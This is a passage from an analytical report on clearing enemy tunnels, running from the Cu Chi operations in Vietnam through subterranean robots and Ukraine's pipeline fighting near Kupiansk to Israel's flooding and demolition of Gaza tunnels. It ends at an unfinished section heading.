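American commanders believed that the headquarters of the Viet Cong's Military Region 4, which directed operations around Saigon, was in the Ho Bo Woods, north of Cu Chi. Operation Crimp aimed to "strike at the very heart" of the Viet Cong organisation, according to the after-action report quoted by HistoryNet. B-52 bombers and artillery struck first, and about 8,000 American and Australian troops then moved in on 8 January.

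The soldiers expected a camp on the surface and found tunnels. Williams, in *VIETNAM*, an Australian account of the operation, describes a network under more than 200 square kilometres. There were about 40 soldiers for each square kilometre, including the gunners, drivers and headquarters staff, and they had a week. Most units threw grenades into the openings or blew them shut. The Australian engineers of 3 Field Troop, led by Captain Alexander MacGregor, instead went in and searched for four days. They brought out ammunition, radio equipment, medical supplies and food. One of the engineers, Corporal Bob Bowtell, died after becoming trapped in a dead end.

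Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 30—January 5*, an official American history page, reports that most of the Viet Cong escaped. The allies killed or captured about 130 and lost 23 dead and 102 wounded. The page also lists 7,500 captured documents and maps, many of which named Viet Cong agents. DVIDS's *Operation CRIMP Nets Trove of Documents (14 JAN 1966)*, by a US Army intelligence historian, gives a figure of 1.5 million documents. Even if the larger figure counts pages, the documents would have to average 200 pages each, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. Both accounts describe the papers as valuable, and DVIDS describes the damage to the tunnels as partial.

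The Viet Cong were using the woods again within seven months, and possibly much sooner. At the start of August 1966, according to bobcat.ws' *vietnam after action reports*, a company of the 5th Infantry Regiment trapped three Viet Cong in bunkers and tunnels there. Mines wounded three Americans as the company closed in. The company could not force the Viet Cong out, so it blew up the whole position.

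### The tunnel rats

After Crimp, Brigadier General Ellis Williamson, commander of the American brigade the Australians had joined, ordered his troops to search tunnels properly before destroying them. MacGregor had called his engineers "tunnel ferrets". An American reporter who had never heard of ferrets wrote "tunnel rats", and the name stuck.

Tunnel rats were volunteers, mostly no taller than about 165 centimetres. They carried a pistol, a knife or bayonet, a torch and sometimes a piece of string. The lead man felt his way forward, checking the floor, walls and roof for tripwires, spikes and trapdoors. Some took silenced revolvers because firing the standard .45 pistol in such a small space could temporarily deafen them. Most went without gas masks because the masks made it even harder to see and breathe.

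The narrow passages took away nearly all of the attackers' advantages. However many soldiers were waiting above, only the first man in the tunnel could shoot, and his torch showed the defenders where he was. But unlike a bomb, he could bring out documents, find the next trapdoor and check whether anyone was still inside. According to HistoryNet, Australians tended to search and map the tunnels, while Americans concentrated on destroying or sealing them.

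There were never enough tunnel rats to search the whole network. Suppose a team can search 200 metres of passage a day. Ten teams would need 160 days to search 320 kilometres, even if they knew where every entrance was. In a 19-day operation, they would search 38 kilometres, or about 12 per cent.

### Gas, water and explosives

Commanders wanted ways to empty or wreck tunnels without sending anyone in. Troops used blowers to push smoke and tear gas through an entrance. This could drive out people near the entrance, and smoke rising from the ground sometimes revealed other openings. But a closed trapdoor or a water seal stopped the gas, and air shafts let some of it escape. Engineers also left powdered tear gas in tunnels to make them unpleasant to reoccupy, but its effect wore off, especially in the damp.

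Engineers pumped acetylene into the tunnels and ignited it. The explosion could collapse shallow passages, and engineers had much less to carry than with ordinary charges. Deeper levels also needed conventional explosives because there was more earth above them to break. The gas had to spread through a tunnel before it could do much damage, so seals and trapdoors protected the passages beyond them.

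Flooding the tunnels required more water than troops could easily supply. In January 1967, they found a main tunnel 600 metres long. If it was 0.8 metres wide and a metre high, filling it would have taken 480,000 litres, or 96 loads from a 5,000-litre tanker, without counting its ten branches. The clay would have slowed drainage, but water settles in the lowest passages first, and anyone on a higher level could wait there or leave by another exit.

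Explosives did the most lasting damage, but only near the charge. If each charge collapsed five metres, the same 600-metre tunnel would need 120 of them, and a 320-kilometre network would need 64,000. Soldiers had to carry the charges in by hand, and when short of time they often blew up only the entrance, which left the rest intact for anyone who dug another way in.

### Operation Cedar Falls, January 1967

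A year after Crimp, the Americans tried again with nearly four times as many troops. Operation Cedar Falls targeted the Iron Triangle, a forested area between the Saigon and Thi Tinh rivers, across the Saigon from the Ho Bo Woods. Citizendium gives the force as 16,000 Americans and 14,000 South Vietnamese. The 25th Infantry Division lined the western side of the Saigon River to stop anyone crossing, while other units blocked the east and swept the triangle from the north.

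The planners had better information than they had for Crimp. Aircraft had plotted Viet Cong radio transmissions, and analysts combined these with other reports to identify likely bases. *III Corps War, January-June 1967*, a history of the radio-tracking flights, reports that 158 of 177 suspected sites in one regiment's area were within 500 metres of the predicted position. That was accurate enough to find a camp, but a soldier looking for a trapdoor still had to search up to 78 hectares of forest around each position.

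Most of the enemy avoided battle. The U.S. Army's *Combat After Action Report* (1968) collects the units' own accounts, including one from a cavalry troop that searched the canals and rice paddies along the river. The troop met mostly groups of two or three, some probably there to harvest rice, and fights seldom lasted more than five minutes. The 173rd Airborne Brigade, which had already swept the Iron Triangle in October 1965, reported that it could not fully assess the bombing because of thick foliage.

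The 25th Division made its biggest find, the 600-metre tunnel, in the Ho Bo Woods on 21 January. Officers believed it had housed a headquarters. It was less than 10 kilometres from the division's base and about three kilometres from where the 5th Infantry had blown up the bunkers in August. According to VHPA's *combat operations after-action report information*, a transcript of the division's report, soldiers took out 60 pounds (27 kilograms) of documents and then destroyed the tunnel. In some accounts, half a million documents came from this tunnel, but 60 pounds of ordinary paper is only about 6,000 sheets. The larger number probably comes from the total for the whole operation, which ABMC, the American agency that looks after overseas war memorials, gives as 491,553 pages.

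The figures for destruction are less reliable. ABMC lists 1,100 bunkers and 400 tunnels for all the units together, yet the 25th Division alone listed 521 tunnels. The division's daily account mentions 136 "underground fortifications" and only five tunnels apart from the headquarters. Since its final list has no line for bunkers, the division seems to have counted bunkers and small shelters as tunnels. None of the totals gives lengths, so each tunnel counted could be anything from a hole for two men to a complex with ten branches.

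The same report does suggest that searching on foot worked better than shelling. The division's guns fired 14,644 high-explosive shells and were credited with destroying six bunkers, while soldiers on the ground destroyed far more. But the gunners were not always trying to hit bunkers, since most of the firing was at places where the enemy might be, to disrupt his movements.

Seventy-two Americans and 11 South Vietnamese died in Cedar Falls. More than 700 Viet Cong were reported killed and 280 taken prisoner, and troops seized enough rice to feed 13,000 soldiers for a year. They also removed nearly 6,000 villagers and levelled the village of Ben Suc. Engineers then set off about 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of explosives in a pit there, hoping to collapse any undiscovered tunnels. One senior officer, quoted by Weapons and Warfare, called the operation "a blow from which the VC in this area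 may never recover".

Bernard Rogers, an American general who took part in Cedar Falls and later wrote the Army's study of it, flew over the Iron Triangle by helicopter two days after the operation ended. He saw people on bicycles and on foot who appeared to be Viet Cong, though he could not be sure from the air, and he saw many more in the second week of February. *Operation Cedar Falls Epilogue* (2017), a less reliable blog post, dates the first return to ten days after the troops left. Both accounts put the Viet Cong back within weeks. The capture of their rice and documents did hurt them, and they needed longer to recover from that than to regain access to the forest.

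### Ploughs and bombers

The Americans increasingly attacked the forest that hid the tunnels. Licht, a retired colonel who served with a land-clearing battalion, explains that defoliants had killed the treetops but left the lowest layer of jungle intact. Engineers turned to the Rome plow, a heavy bulldozer with a sharp blade that cut trees off near the ground. The plows exposed entrances, crushed some shallow passages and left fighters with fewer places to move unseen. They could not reach the deeper levels, and the undergrowth grew back if nobody returned to cut it. According to the U.S. Army's *Operational Report* (1970), one engineer battalion was still clearing land across the region around Saigon between February and April 1970.

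More B-52s became available after the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in November 1968, and in 1969 they bombed Cu Chi and the Iron Triangle heavily. Long strings of bombs could break into tunnels that nobody had found. Some sections caved in and others were exposed, but most of the network survived, for the reasons given in the section on bombing.

### Were the tunnels ever put out of use?

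The tunnels were never physically eradicated. Neither of the big operations found more than part of the network, and later bombing left most of it standing. Visitors can still crawl through some of the tunnels, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tunnels at one of the two tourist sites are reconstructions and workers have widened others.

On the eve of the Tet Offensive, fighters still used the tunnels to hide and to move supplies towards Saigon, and communist commanders are said to have planned part of the attack in underground rooms there. The Vietnamese government has since restored those rooms and has an interest in making them seem important, but the Viet Cong's quick return after Cedar Falls makes it easy to believe that they were using the tunnels a year later.

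The situation in 1969 and 1970 is harder to establish. The British journalists Tom Mangold and John Penycate, who wrote *The Tunnels of Cu Chi*, learned about the tunnels from people on both sides. According to a reader on Goodreads, they met Nguyen Thanh Linh, a captain who had commanded the Cu Chi guerrillas, while reporting in Vietnam in 1978. Another reader, summarising the book on LibraryThing, writes that defoliants, ploughs and B-52s "essentially destroyed" the guerrillas after Tet, along with the whole district. This account is second-hand, but it fits what happened to the Viet Cong elsewhere. They lost many of their most experienced people in 1968, when they left their hiding places to attack towns, much as the Japanese had left their caves on Okinawa in May 1945. Anzac Portal's *Clearing Vietcong tunnels during the Vietnam War* cites a Vietnamese estimate that 12,000 fighters and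 civilians died in Cu Chi over the whole war.

Some tunnels, however, were still worth searching in 1969, when the 1st Engineer Battalion had a team of tunnel rats at work. The land clearing of 1970 suggests that commanders expected the enemy to use any cover left standing. Most likely, the network had become a refuge for small groups and could no longer support large attacks. In this report's terms, the Americans had largely neutralised it without destroying it. They did so mainly by killing the people who used it and stripping the land that fed and hid them. Clearing the tunnels contributed much less.

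### Why clearing without staying failed

Crimp and Cedar Falls together put large forces in the area for 26 of the 384 days between the start of the first and the end of the second. Smaller units passed through in between, but for most of that time the Viet Cong could dig, restock and recruit. They did not need to defend a tunnel against a search, because they could slip away, as most of them did during Crimp, and return once the troops had gone. They could then reuse any undamaged passages, and repairing the rest took only labour. By contrast, the garrisons of Iwo Jima and Okinawa could not escape or replace their dead.

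The American troops left because their commanders needed them elsewhere. Less than four weeks after Cedar Falls ended, about 30,000 were in Operation Junction City, farther north, looking for another communist headquarters. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, was trying to wear down the enemy's main units across the country, and he did not have enough soldiers to also occupy every district those units might return to.

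A permanent base nearby was no substitute for holding the ground above the tunnels. The 25th Division had been at Cu Chi for about a year when it found the headquarters tunnel in the Ho Bo Woods. During Cedar Falls, one of its brigades made the village of Phu Hoa Dong safe enough for the South Vietnamese district chief to move his office back, but the division's report described the people there as "extremely hostile" to the Americans after many years of Viet Cong control. Holding the village would have required protecting that office for years and getting the villagers to stop feeding the guerrillas and warning them of patrols. Removing the villagers cut off some of that help, but it also gave them a strong reason to support the Viet Cong.

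## Sending robots and drones underground

At Cu Chi, a soldier had to crawl into a tunnel to find out what was there. An army can now send a robot or a small drone first, so that a booby trap destroys a machine instead of killing a person. But machines that work well on the surface often fail underground because they lose satellite navigation and radio contact, get stuck on rubble, or run out of power before they can return.

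### Why machines fail below ground

Satellite signals are too weak to get through more than a little earth or concrete, so an underground robot must work out its position from its own movements. It may count the turns of its wheels or compare one laser scan of the walls with the next. Small errors add up. A long gallery that looks the same everywhere also gives the robot little to compare. Dust and smoke make this harder by scattering the light from its lamps and lasers.

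Radio waves fade quickly in rock and wet soil, so a robot's signal mostly has to travel back along the open passage, and it weakens sharply at each bend. The loss is measured in decibels, and every ten decibels means a tenfold drop in power. At 5.8 gigahertz, a frequency used for Wi-Fi, a signal loses about 88 decibels over 100 metres of open air. Suppose the loss over the same distance in a tunnel is similar, each right-angled bend adds 20 decibels, and the receiver can tolerate a total loss of 110. The robot would stay in contact after the first bend, with a loss of 108 decibels, but lose contact after the second, with a loss of 128. It would then need to transmit with about 60 times the power to restore contact.

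Stairs, mud and rubble stop many robots, and those that can cross them tend to be slow or have short battery lives. Rouček, Pecka and colleagues (2021), in *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments*, give figures for the machines that a Czech and Canadian team entered in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. The last column below is calculated from their figures and assumes that the robot travels at full speed along a clear passage, then comes back:

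| Robot | Speed (metres per second) | Running time | Farthest point it could return from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | 1 | 1.5 hours | 2,700 metres |
| Tracked | 0.4 | 1.5 hours | 1,080 metres |
| Six-legged | 0.2 | 1 hour | 360 metres |
| Drone | 1 | 10–20 minutes | 300–600 metres |

The wheeled robot goes farthest but is the worst at getting past obstacles. The drone can fly over rubble and up a shaft, but it can carry only 400 grams, and extra weight shortens its flight.

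### Relays, cables and robots that work alone

One remedy for radio loss is to have the robot drop small relays as it goes. A relay at the first bend would pick up the signal and resend it at full strength, so the second bend would no longer cut the robot off. But relays take up space, and the Czech and Canadian team's wheeled robot had room for 16 in one round of the contest and, after a redesign, only four in the next. The team's relays also carried little data, which suits short reports better than live video. A long chain is fragile too, because one broken relay cuts off everything beyond it. If each relay has a 95 per cent chance of working, a chain of eight works only 66 per cent of the time, even before the defenders remove any.

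An optical fibre can carry video round any number of bends. *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022) describes a rover that trailed a fibre into the tunnel and carried a powerful antenna, so that other robots could connect to it by radio deeper inside. However, a trailing fibre can snag on rubble or break, and defenders can cut it.

The third approach is to let the robot work without contact. In *NeBula*, Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2021) expected their robots to leave the radio network soon after entering, because relays would usually cover only the area near the entrance. The robots explored by themselves, then returned to the network to send their data. A fast robot could also collect data from one that was too slow or too damaged to come back.

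This also frees the operator, who can steer only one robot at a time by remote control. But the operator doesn't learn what a robot has found until it gets back into contact. A tracked robot that finds an ambush 500 metres beyond the last relay needs about 21 minutes to do that. If the defenders destroy it on the way, the operator knows only that it didn't return, and a flat battery could equally be the reason.

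### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The DARPA contest cost $82 million over three years and attracted 20 teams with more than 300 members. DARPA designed it with both rescue work and military use in mind. Teams competed in a coal mine in August 2019 and in a nuclear power plant that had never opened in February 2020. DARPA cancelled a round in natural caves, then combined all three kinds of terrain in a final course in a cavern at Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021.

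*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) explains the rules of the final. Each team had 30 minutes to set up and 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins, mobile phones, backpacks and rooms filled with gas. It scored a point for each object if it named the type correctly and gave the position to within five metres, which is difficult without satellite navigation. Only one person could direct the robots or see what they sent back, and a limit on the number of reports discouraged guessing.

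The winner, CERBERUS, was a joint European and American team that used walking and flying robots. CERBERUS and an Australian team each found 23 of the 40 objects, and CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier.

The robots had improved quickly. Rouček and colleagues report that walking robots from two teams, including CERBERUS, did badly in the mine in 2019 because they slipped. Two years later, walking robots were central to the winning team. Rouček and colleagues also write that robots were destroyed "rather often" in field experiments, and their paper includes a photograph from the nuclear plant of a crashed drone with a six-legged robot nearby.

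Finding 23 of 40 objects is good for a first look at an unknown place, but it would be a poor basis for sending people in. An army that found booby traps at the same rate would miss 17 out of 40. The teams' task was also easier than a besieger's in some ways, because they knew what kinds of object to look for, and nobody shot at the robots or hid the objects behind a false wall.

More recent tests have had a more military focus, but their results are harder to judge. InternetUA's *Бойові роботи і дрони під землею* (2026), relaying a Defense News report, describes a private training site in a Mussolini-era fuel depot near Parma, Italy. The site has more than two kilometres of tunnel, which staff can fill with smoke. Four-legged robots go in first with thermal cameras and laser sensors and send a three-dimensional map to the assault team's tablet. Special forces from 17 countries train there,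 but the report gives no success rates.

In November 2026, a Ukrainian unit reported that one of its ground robots had driven almost 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator's help. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* explains that soldiers had laser-scanned the whole route beforehand. The robot was apparently on the surface, and a besieger could rarely scan an enemy's tunnel in advance. The trip is better evidence that robots can carry supplies along known routes than that they can explore unknown ones.

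### Drones, robots and dogs in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli units have often sent a small drone, a ground robot or a dog carrying a camera into a tunnel ahead of soldiers. A dog can smell explosives, climb over rubble and find its way back in the dark. But defenders can shoot the dog, and its camera has the same trouble transmitting by radio underground as a robot's.

Israel has published little about how often the machines failed, so it is hard to say how many lives they saved. A robot's camera might well have shown only a dead end at the hollow-sounding wall or the barrier of sacks that soldiers had to open by hand.

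### Operation Veles

Robots have also fought underground in northeastern Ukraine, in disused gas pipelines near the city of Kupiansk. Russian troops had already used pipes or drainage tunnels to get behind Ukrainian positions at Avdiivka in January 2024 and Sudzha in March 2025, as RFE/RL's *Pipeline Dreams* recounts. In September 2025, they travelled up to 13 kilometres through the pipelines towards Kupiansk, passing under the Oskil River on low carts and electric scooters. The journey took about four days but hid them from drones.

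Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, first tried to stop the Russians at the pipeline's exits. Its drones watched for men climbing out, and one of its sergeants said the men usually survived for ten minutes, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine defends Kupiansk from Russian troops crawling through pipes*. When the Ukrainians destroyed an exit, the Russians dug another. Some stretches had up to ten openings, so a drone watching one would miss the others, as Volný points out in *Ukrajinci vlezli do plynovodu, kterým se Rusové plížili pod Oskilem do týlu*.

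Khartiia's commander, Ihor Obolenskyi, asked the state energy company for maps. The maps showed at least 57 pipes under the combat zone, most one to two metres wide, according to UNN's *The tactics of fighting in gas pipelines*. Few besiegers get such good plans of an enemy's tunnels, but these couldn't show what the Russians had built inside the pipes.

A ground robot went in first and found sandbag barricades with machine guns behind them, according to Dir.bg's *Подземна война се води в мрака под фронтовата линия в Украйна*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Ukrainians later learned that the Russians had dug large shelters beside and beneath the pipe, where soldiers had lived for months. Khartiia sent in robots loaded with explosives to blow up the barricades and also used remotely controlled machine guns. Sometimes the robots could not get through the sandbags, earth and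 bodies.

Soldiers therefore still had to fight in the pipe, which was about 1.2 metres wide. They moved in single file, wearing gas masks, and some of their enemies were only about four metres apart, according to UA.News' *Russia is preparing for an underground war*. Electric winches pulled men along on wheeled carts. Dirt jammed their weapons, crawling injured their knees, and some men spent up to a month underground, according to the corps' posts, quoted in CBS News' *Ukrainian troops say they battled through underground gas pipeline to launch attack*.

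Khartiia says it had no satellite navigation or stable radio in the pipe and used communication and navigation equipment of its own design, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Khartia Corps conducts world’s first underground counter-offensive operation*. The pipe's narrowness would have caused some of the trouble. A radio wave can travel along an empty metal pipe only if its wavelength is less than about 1.7 times the pipe's diameter. In a 1.2-metre pipe, this rules out frequencies below about 146 megahertz, including the 30 to 88 megahertz that many army radios use. A 50-megahertz signal would lose about 25 decibels per metre, leaving a ten-billionth of its power after four metres. Wi-Fi frequencies can travel along the pipe, but people and barricades obstruct them.

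On 22 October 2026, Khartiia announced that its troops had advanced about 15 kilometres underground and come out behind the Russians. Obolenskyi has also said the corps regained about 14 kilometres of pipeline in roughly six months of fighting. That averages about 80 metres a day, a little slower than the American advance on Okinawa in April 1945, although Khartiia had to take only a single narrow passage.

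The corps claimed more than 30 prisoners and more than 100 Russian casualties. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian troops infiltrate Russian rear through gas pipelines near Kupiansk, Khartiia says* notes that the original claim was unverified. President Volodymyr Zelensky repeated the figures on 27 October, but they remain unverified. Babel's *Operation “Veles* counts killed and wounded together in the casualty figure, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine builds combat robots to hunt Russian troops in underground gas pipelines* reports more than 100 killed. Russian authorities have acknowledged a Ukrainian raid, so there is little reason to doubt that the operation took place, but this does not confirm its length or the losses.

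Khartiia is now adapting more ground robots to fit inside pipes. The commander of its robot battalion says the machines sold for tunnel work are mostly built for jobs such as digging subways and are far too big. Tom's Hardware reports that the project followed Veles, whereas Ракурс's *В Україні розробили роботизовані комплекси для боїв у трубопроводах* says engineers developed the robots for the operation. Both could be partly right, since Khartiia used robots during the fighting and is still working on new designs. Khartiia has not said how the new robots will be armed or communicate, or when they will be ready, according to Geekweek's *Ukraina rozwija broń do walki w ciasnych tunelach. Będzie sama gonić Rosjan*.

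### What machines can take over

Robots and drones are most useful for scouting a passage before soldiers enter it. A robot that finds a machine gun round a bend is still useful if the gun destroys it, as long as the operators receive the picture. Machines are also good at mapping open passages, because a laser scanner records the shape of a gallery faster than a person with a tape measure and a compass. A map accurate to five metres is good enough for planning an assault, but not for drilling into a narrow gallery from above.

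People are still better at slow physical work, such as digging through a barricade or testing a wall for a hidden passage. They also have to deal with whoever is inside. Volný reports that Khartiia cut off dozens of Russians in the pipeline and persuaded them to surrender. The corps says its troops once held their fire because retreating Russians had forced civilians, including children, into the pipe. An operator watching through a robot's camera could make the same decision, but only while the connection lasted.

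Soldiers also had to keep guarding any stretch they cleared, because the Russians went around damaged sections and broke into the pipes elsewhere.

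## Flooding, blasting and filling tunnels: Gaza, 2023 to 2026

An army that can't post guards in every tunnel it clears has to make the tunnels unusable before it moves on. Israel has been trying to do this in Gaza since it invaded in October 2023. Its forces have blown up shafts, pumped in seawater, sent soldiers inside, demolished long stretches of tunnel and poured in concrete. Most of the seawater drained away. Explosives and concrete ruin a tunnel, but using them takes a lot of material and time, and troops have to hold the ground above while engineers work.

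### Estimates of the network's size

Hamas gave differing figures for the total length of the tunnels. In 2021, one of its representatives in Lebanon said more than 360 kilometres, while Sinwar said about 500. *Israel Is Flooding Some of the Tunnels Beneath Gaza* (2024), a Hot Air blog post relaying a New York Times report, says the estimate rose in January 2024 from 250–300 miles to 350–450 miles (560–720 kilometres). Gaza is 25 miles long, so the new estimate is equivalent to 14 to 18 tunnels running its full length.

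The count of shafts has grown even more, from early estimates of between 5,000 and 6,000. In February 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Y., who heads the Israeli Southern Command's underground warfare branch, told Israel Hayom that troops had examined and marked a number of shafts "closer to tens of thousands than to a few thousand". With 10,000 shafts, a 600-kilometre network would have one every 60 metres. His count may include holes that led nowhere, since the army set up the system to record every shaft its troops found.

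Individual tunnels also turned out to be longer than they first seemed. In December 2025, the army showed journalists the Rafah tunnel where Hamas had kept Hadar Goldin's body, and said it was more than 7 kilometres long and up to 25 metres deep, according to Arab News' *Israeli army takes journalists into a tunnel in a Gaza city* (2025). By the following summer, the army said the tunnel was more than 16 kilometres long and had about 80 rooms.

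Exploration can also lower an estimate. In May 2024, an Israeli official told the International Court of Justice that about 50 tunnels crossed from Gaza into Egypt. Troops later found roughly 200 tunnels near the border, but only nine crossed it, and all nine were already blocked or collapsed, according to All Israel News' *Hamas’ Rafah Brigade is dismantled, 80% of Philadelphi tunnels are destroyed*.

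### What Hamas built and what it cost

John Spencer, who chairs urban warfare studies at the Modern War Institute, divides the tunnels by purpose. Small tactical tunnels ran between buildings so that a squad could hold a street. Larger ones connected the areas of different battalions and brigades, and some ran for a mile under the river basin in central Gaza to link north and south. Each company, battalion and brigade had its own tunnels.

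The tunnels varied just as much in quality. Israeli officers told Israel Hayom about a six-metre-wide tunnel in the north that vehicles drove through, another in Gaza City with a lift, and a workshop 30 metres down where Hamas mixed explosives. Senior leaders' tunnels had painted walls and conference rooms, while ordinary fighters' tunnels in Rafah were filthy. Hamas kept its intelligence data in a room 13 metres under a United Nations compound and powered the room from the building above.

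Spencer writes that captured documents and Israeli investigations suggest Hamas spent a year and $275,000 digging each kilometre of standard tunnel. At that price, 600 kilometres would cost $165 million. Some analysts put the real total at over $1 billion, which would make sense if a large share of the network was deep, wide or full of rooms. At a kilometre a year, 40 crews could have dug the whole network in 15 years. That pace is 2.7 metres a day, well below the 6 to 11 metres that Israeli officers give for digging before the war. The slower figure may include time spent lining and equipping the tunnel.

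### Staying out and closing shafts

When the war began, Israel had a brigade-sized force trained for tunnels, which Spencer says no other army had. Its main unit was Yahalom, the army's specialist combat engineers. The army expected to leave tunnels to these specialists and send ordinary troops underground only as a last resort. Commanders attached Yahalom squads to as many advancing units as they could. When soldiers found a shaft, they secured it and waited for the engineers.

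This was slow because there were so many shafts, and many suspected ones were wells or other civilian structures. It was also dangerous, and in early November 2023 a booby-trapped entrance killed five soldiers. Hamas had built explosives into the walls of some tunnels so that its fighters could arm them and leave quickly. The army soon taught ordinary soldiers to recognise and secure a shaft themselves, which let units move faster.

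Blowing up a shaft closed one entrance, but the fighters could use another. In northern Gaza, Israeli units spent a week at a time fighting over single neighbourhoods because Hamas squads kept coming up, shooting and going back down. The army needed a way to reach the people below without sending soldiers after them.

### Pumping in seawater

Flooding is an old method of war, as the Lieber Institute's *Flooding Hamas Tunnels* (2023) points out, and Egypt used sewage and seawater to collapse smuggling tunnels on its border with Gaza between 2013 and 2019. In November 2023, Israel set up five large pumps near the al-Shati refugee camp on the coast. American officials quoted by Naharnet said the pumps could move thousands of cubic metres of water an hour and flood the tunnels within weeks. Pumping had begun by mid-December, according to Globes' *Israel begins flooding Hamas tunnels*.

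Flooding the tunnels would have been practical if their walls had held water. If an average tunnel is one metre wide and two metres high, each kilometre holds 2,000 cubic metres and a 600-kilometre network holds 1.2 million. Five pumps, each moving 1,000 cubic metres an hour, would fill it in ten days.

The tunnels' concrete lining was porous, and the sand behind it absorbed the water. If each square metre of wall and floor let through 100 litres an hour, a full kilometre of tunnel, with 5,000 square metres of such surface, would lose 500 cubic metres an hour. A pump delivering 1,000 cubic metres an hour could keep only two kilometres full, however long it ran, because leakage over that length would equal the pump's output. Five such pumps could keep ten kilometres full.

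Spencer reports only one detailed result, and it fits this picture. An Israeli officer told him that a small tunnel took two weeks to fill, and fighters then came up. If the walls were watertight, a pump of that size would fill 500 metres of gallery in an hour. Hamas had also put drainage holes in some tunnels, and blast doors held the water back in others. The tunnels that Egypt had flooded were much cruder, so its success was a poor guide to how well flooding would work against Hamas's tunnels.

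On 30 January 2024, the Israeli army confirmed the flooding and called it a breakthrough. Ynetnews' *IDF's 'breakthrough' Atlantis project floods Gaza tunnels with massive amounts of water* notes that the announcement followed an American report that the project, codenamed Atlantis, had been only partly successful. The army said it used the method only in suitable places.

About half a year later, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published an investigation based on internal documents and accounts from people who had worked on the project. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Army's Plan to Flood Hamas Tunnels Fails* summarises the findings. The army had revived a plan drawn up years earlier for a different type of tunnel. Most Hamas fighters had gone underground early in the war, and the head of Southern Command, Major General Yaron Finkelman, was pressing for a way to reach them. Israel's Water Authority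 formed one team of experts to plan the pumping and another to study how much water would leak through the tunnel walls, but the army started flooding the tunnels before the teams had finished.

One commander said the project tied up an entire division for a month and a half, with naval commandos joining pipes and infantry guarding them. About three weeks after the pumping began, the experts complained in writing that the army was ignoring their instructions and had not taken the measurements they requested. As a result, nobody knew how far the water had spread, whom it had harmed or what it had damaged, even though a defence source thought hostages had very likely been in one of the flooded tunnels.

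The army had quietly stopped using the system by the time Haaretz published its findings. The investigation relies largely on unnamed insiders who were angry about how the project was run, but Spencer, who is far more sympathetic to the army, also concludes that flooding had little effect. A Yahalom officer told Israel Hayom that in August 2025 his unit still used liquids, among other means, to drive fighters away from hostages, and that it could control the strength of the flow. He did not say what the liquids were or how much his unit used. This was a narrower task than flooding a network, because the engineers only had to affect people in a particular tunnel for a short time.

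### The dispute over groundwater

The leaks that made the flooding fail also worried environmental scientists, because the seawater escaped into the ground above and around Gaza's main source of fresh water. The army said it had chosen places where flooding would not harm the groundwater. Some water researchers quoted in Scientific American's *As Israel Floods Gaza’s Tunnels with Seawater, Scientists Worry about Aquifer Contamination* feared the seawater would devastate already scarce water supplies, and thought it might also undermine buildings. Others told Middle East Eye that salt could damage crops, and one said the effects could amount to a breach of international humanitarian law. Israeli environmental experts and the American government also raised concerns.

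Seawater contains roughly 80 times as much chloride as the usual recommended limit for drinking water, so one cubic metre that mixes evenly with fresh groundwater can push about 80 cubic metres over that limit. A long attempt to keep leaking tunnels full would have put far more salt into the ground than filling them once. In the illustration above, five pumps running for a month would send 3.6 million cubic metres of seawater underground, three times the volume of the whole network.

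The army probably pumped much less than that, since it abandoned the project. Wells near the coast were already salty before the war, and the fighting wrecked sewage and water systems across Gaza, so it would be hard to isolate the harm from flooding. The scientists' warning was a reasonable forecast at the time, but nobody seems to have measured the result.

### Entering the tunnels during an attack

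A different approach developed in Khan Younis, in the south, where Brigadier General Dan Goldfus commanded the 98th Division. Units in northern Gaza had cleared the streets first and entered tunnels only after searching them for traps. Hamas fighters used the delay to retreat to other tunnels and mine the ones they left.

Goldfus had his soldiers study the tunnels they captured, including how Hamas guarded them, and went underground with the troops himself. When he thought the division understood the local network, he sent commandos and engineers into uncleared tunnels while other brigades attacked on the surface. Hamas could no longer assume that an attack would come only from above. The division gradually learned to synchronize the two movements, and other units copied its methods.

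The tunnel rats of Cu Chi had also crawled into occupied tunnels, but the people they were looking for could often leave by another exit. In Khan Younis, Israeli troops were above many of the exits, and sometimes more than one force was below. The soldiers also had equipment for breathing, navigating and communicating underground. Spencer calls this a transformation in underground warfare. He may be right, but he gives no casualty figures for the raids and no count of the tunnels taken, so the raids are hard to compare with the slower method.

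Entering the tunnels was a way to beat the people using them, but Spencer acknowledges that Goldfus's division had no good way to destroy the tunnels afterwards.

### Demolishing long stretches

Engineers usually had to put explosives along the whole length of a tunnel. According to Spencer, this takes about 15 tonnes of TNT per kilometre when soldiers lay it by hand, or 12 tonnes of liquid explosive pumped down through boreholes. A 600-kilometre network would need 9,000 tonnes by hand or 7,200 tonnes by pumping. The army soon ran short of suitable explosives and strung together whatever it had, including anti-tank mines and munitions captured from Hamas.

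Finding a tunnel and making it safe to enter takes much longer than blowing it up. The commander of an engineering battalion told Israel Hayom that one of his companies had destroyed 1.5 kilometres of tunnel in a single Saturday. In Beit Hanoun, in northeastern Gaza, engineers needed several months to destroy just over 11 kilometres, according to Ynetnews' *IDF demolishes Hamas’ ‘northern fortress’ in Beit Hanoun*. Much of the work there was systematic drilling to locate hidden galleries and rule out others.

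Fabian (2026), in *IDF says it recently destroyed tunnel in north Gaza*, reports the army's claim that the brigade responsible for northern Gaza and Yahalom had demolished more than 26 kilometres of tunnel since the ceasefire of October 2025. The total probably includes Beit Hanoun and averages about 80 metres a day over nearly 11 months. At that rate, one brigade would need about 20 years to demolish 600 kilometres. Several brigades were working at once, but they were working under a ceasefire, in territory that Israel controlled and most residents had left.

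Blowing up a tunnel also wrecks what is above it. The army told JNS that it is impossible to dismantle a military target under a building without damaging the building. That helps explain the amount of rubble in Gaza, although bombing, ground fighting and the deliberate demolition of houses also did much of the damage.

### Cutting the Strip into parts

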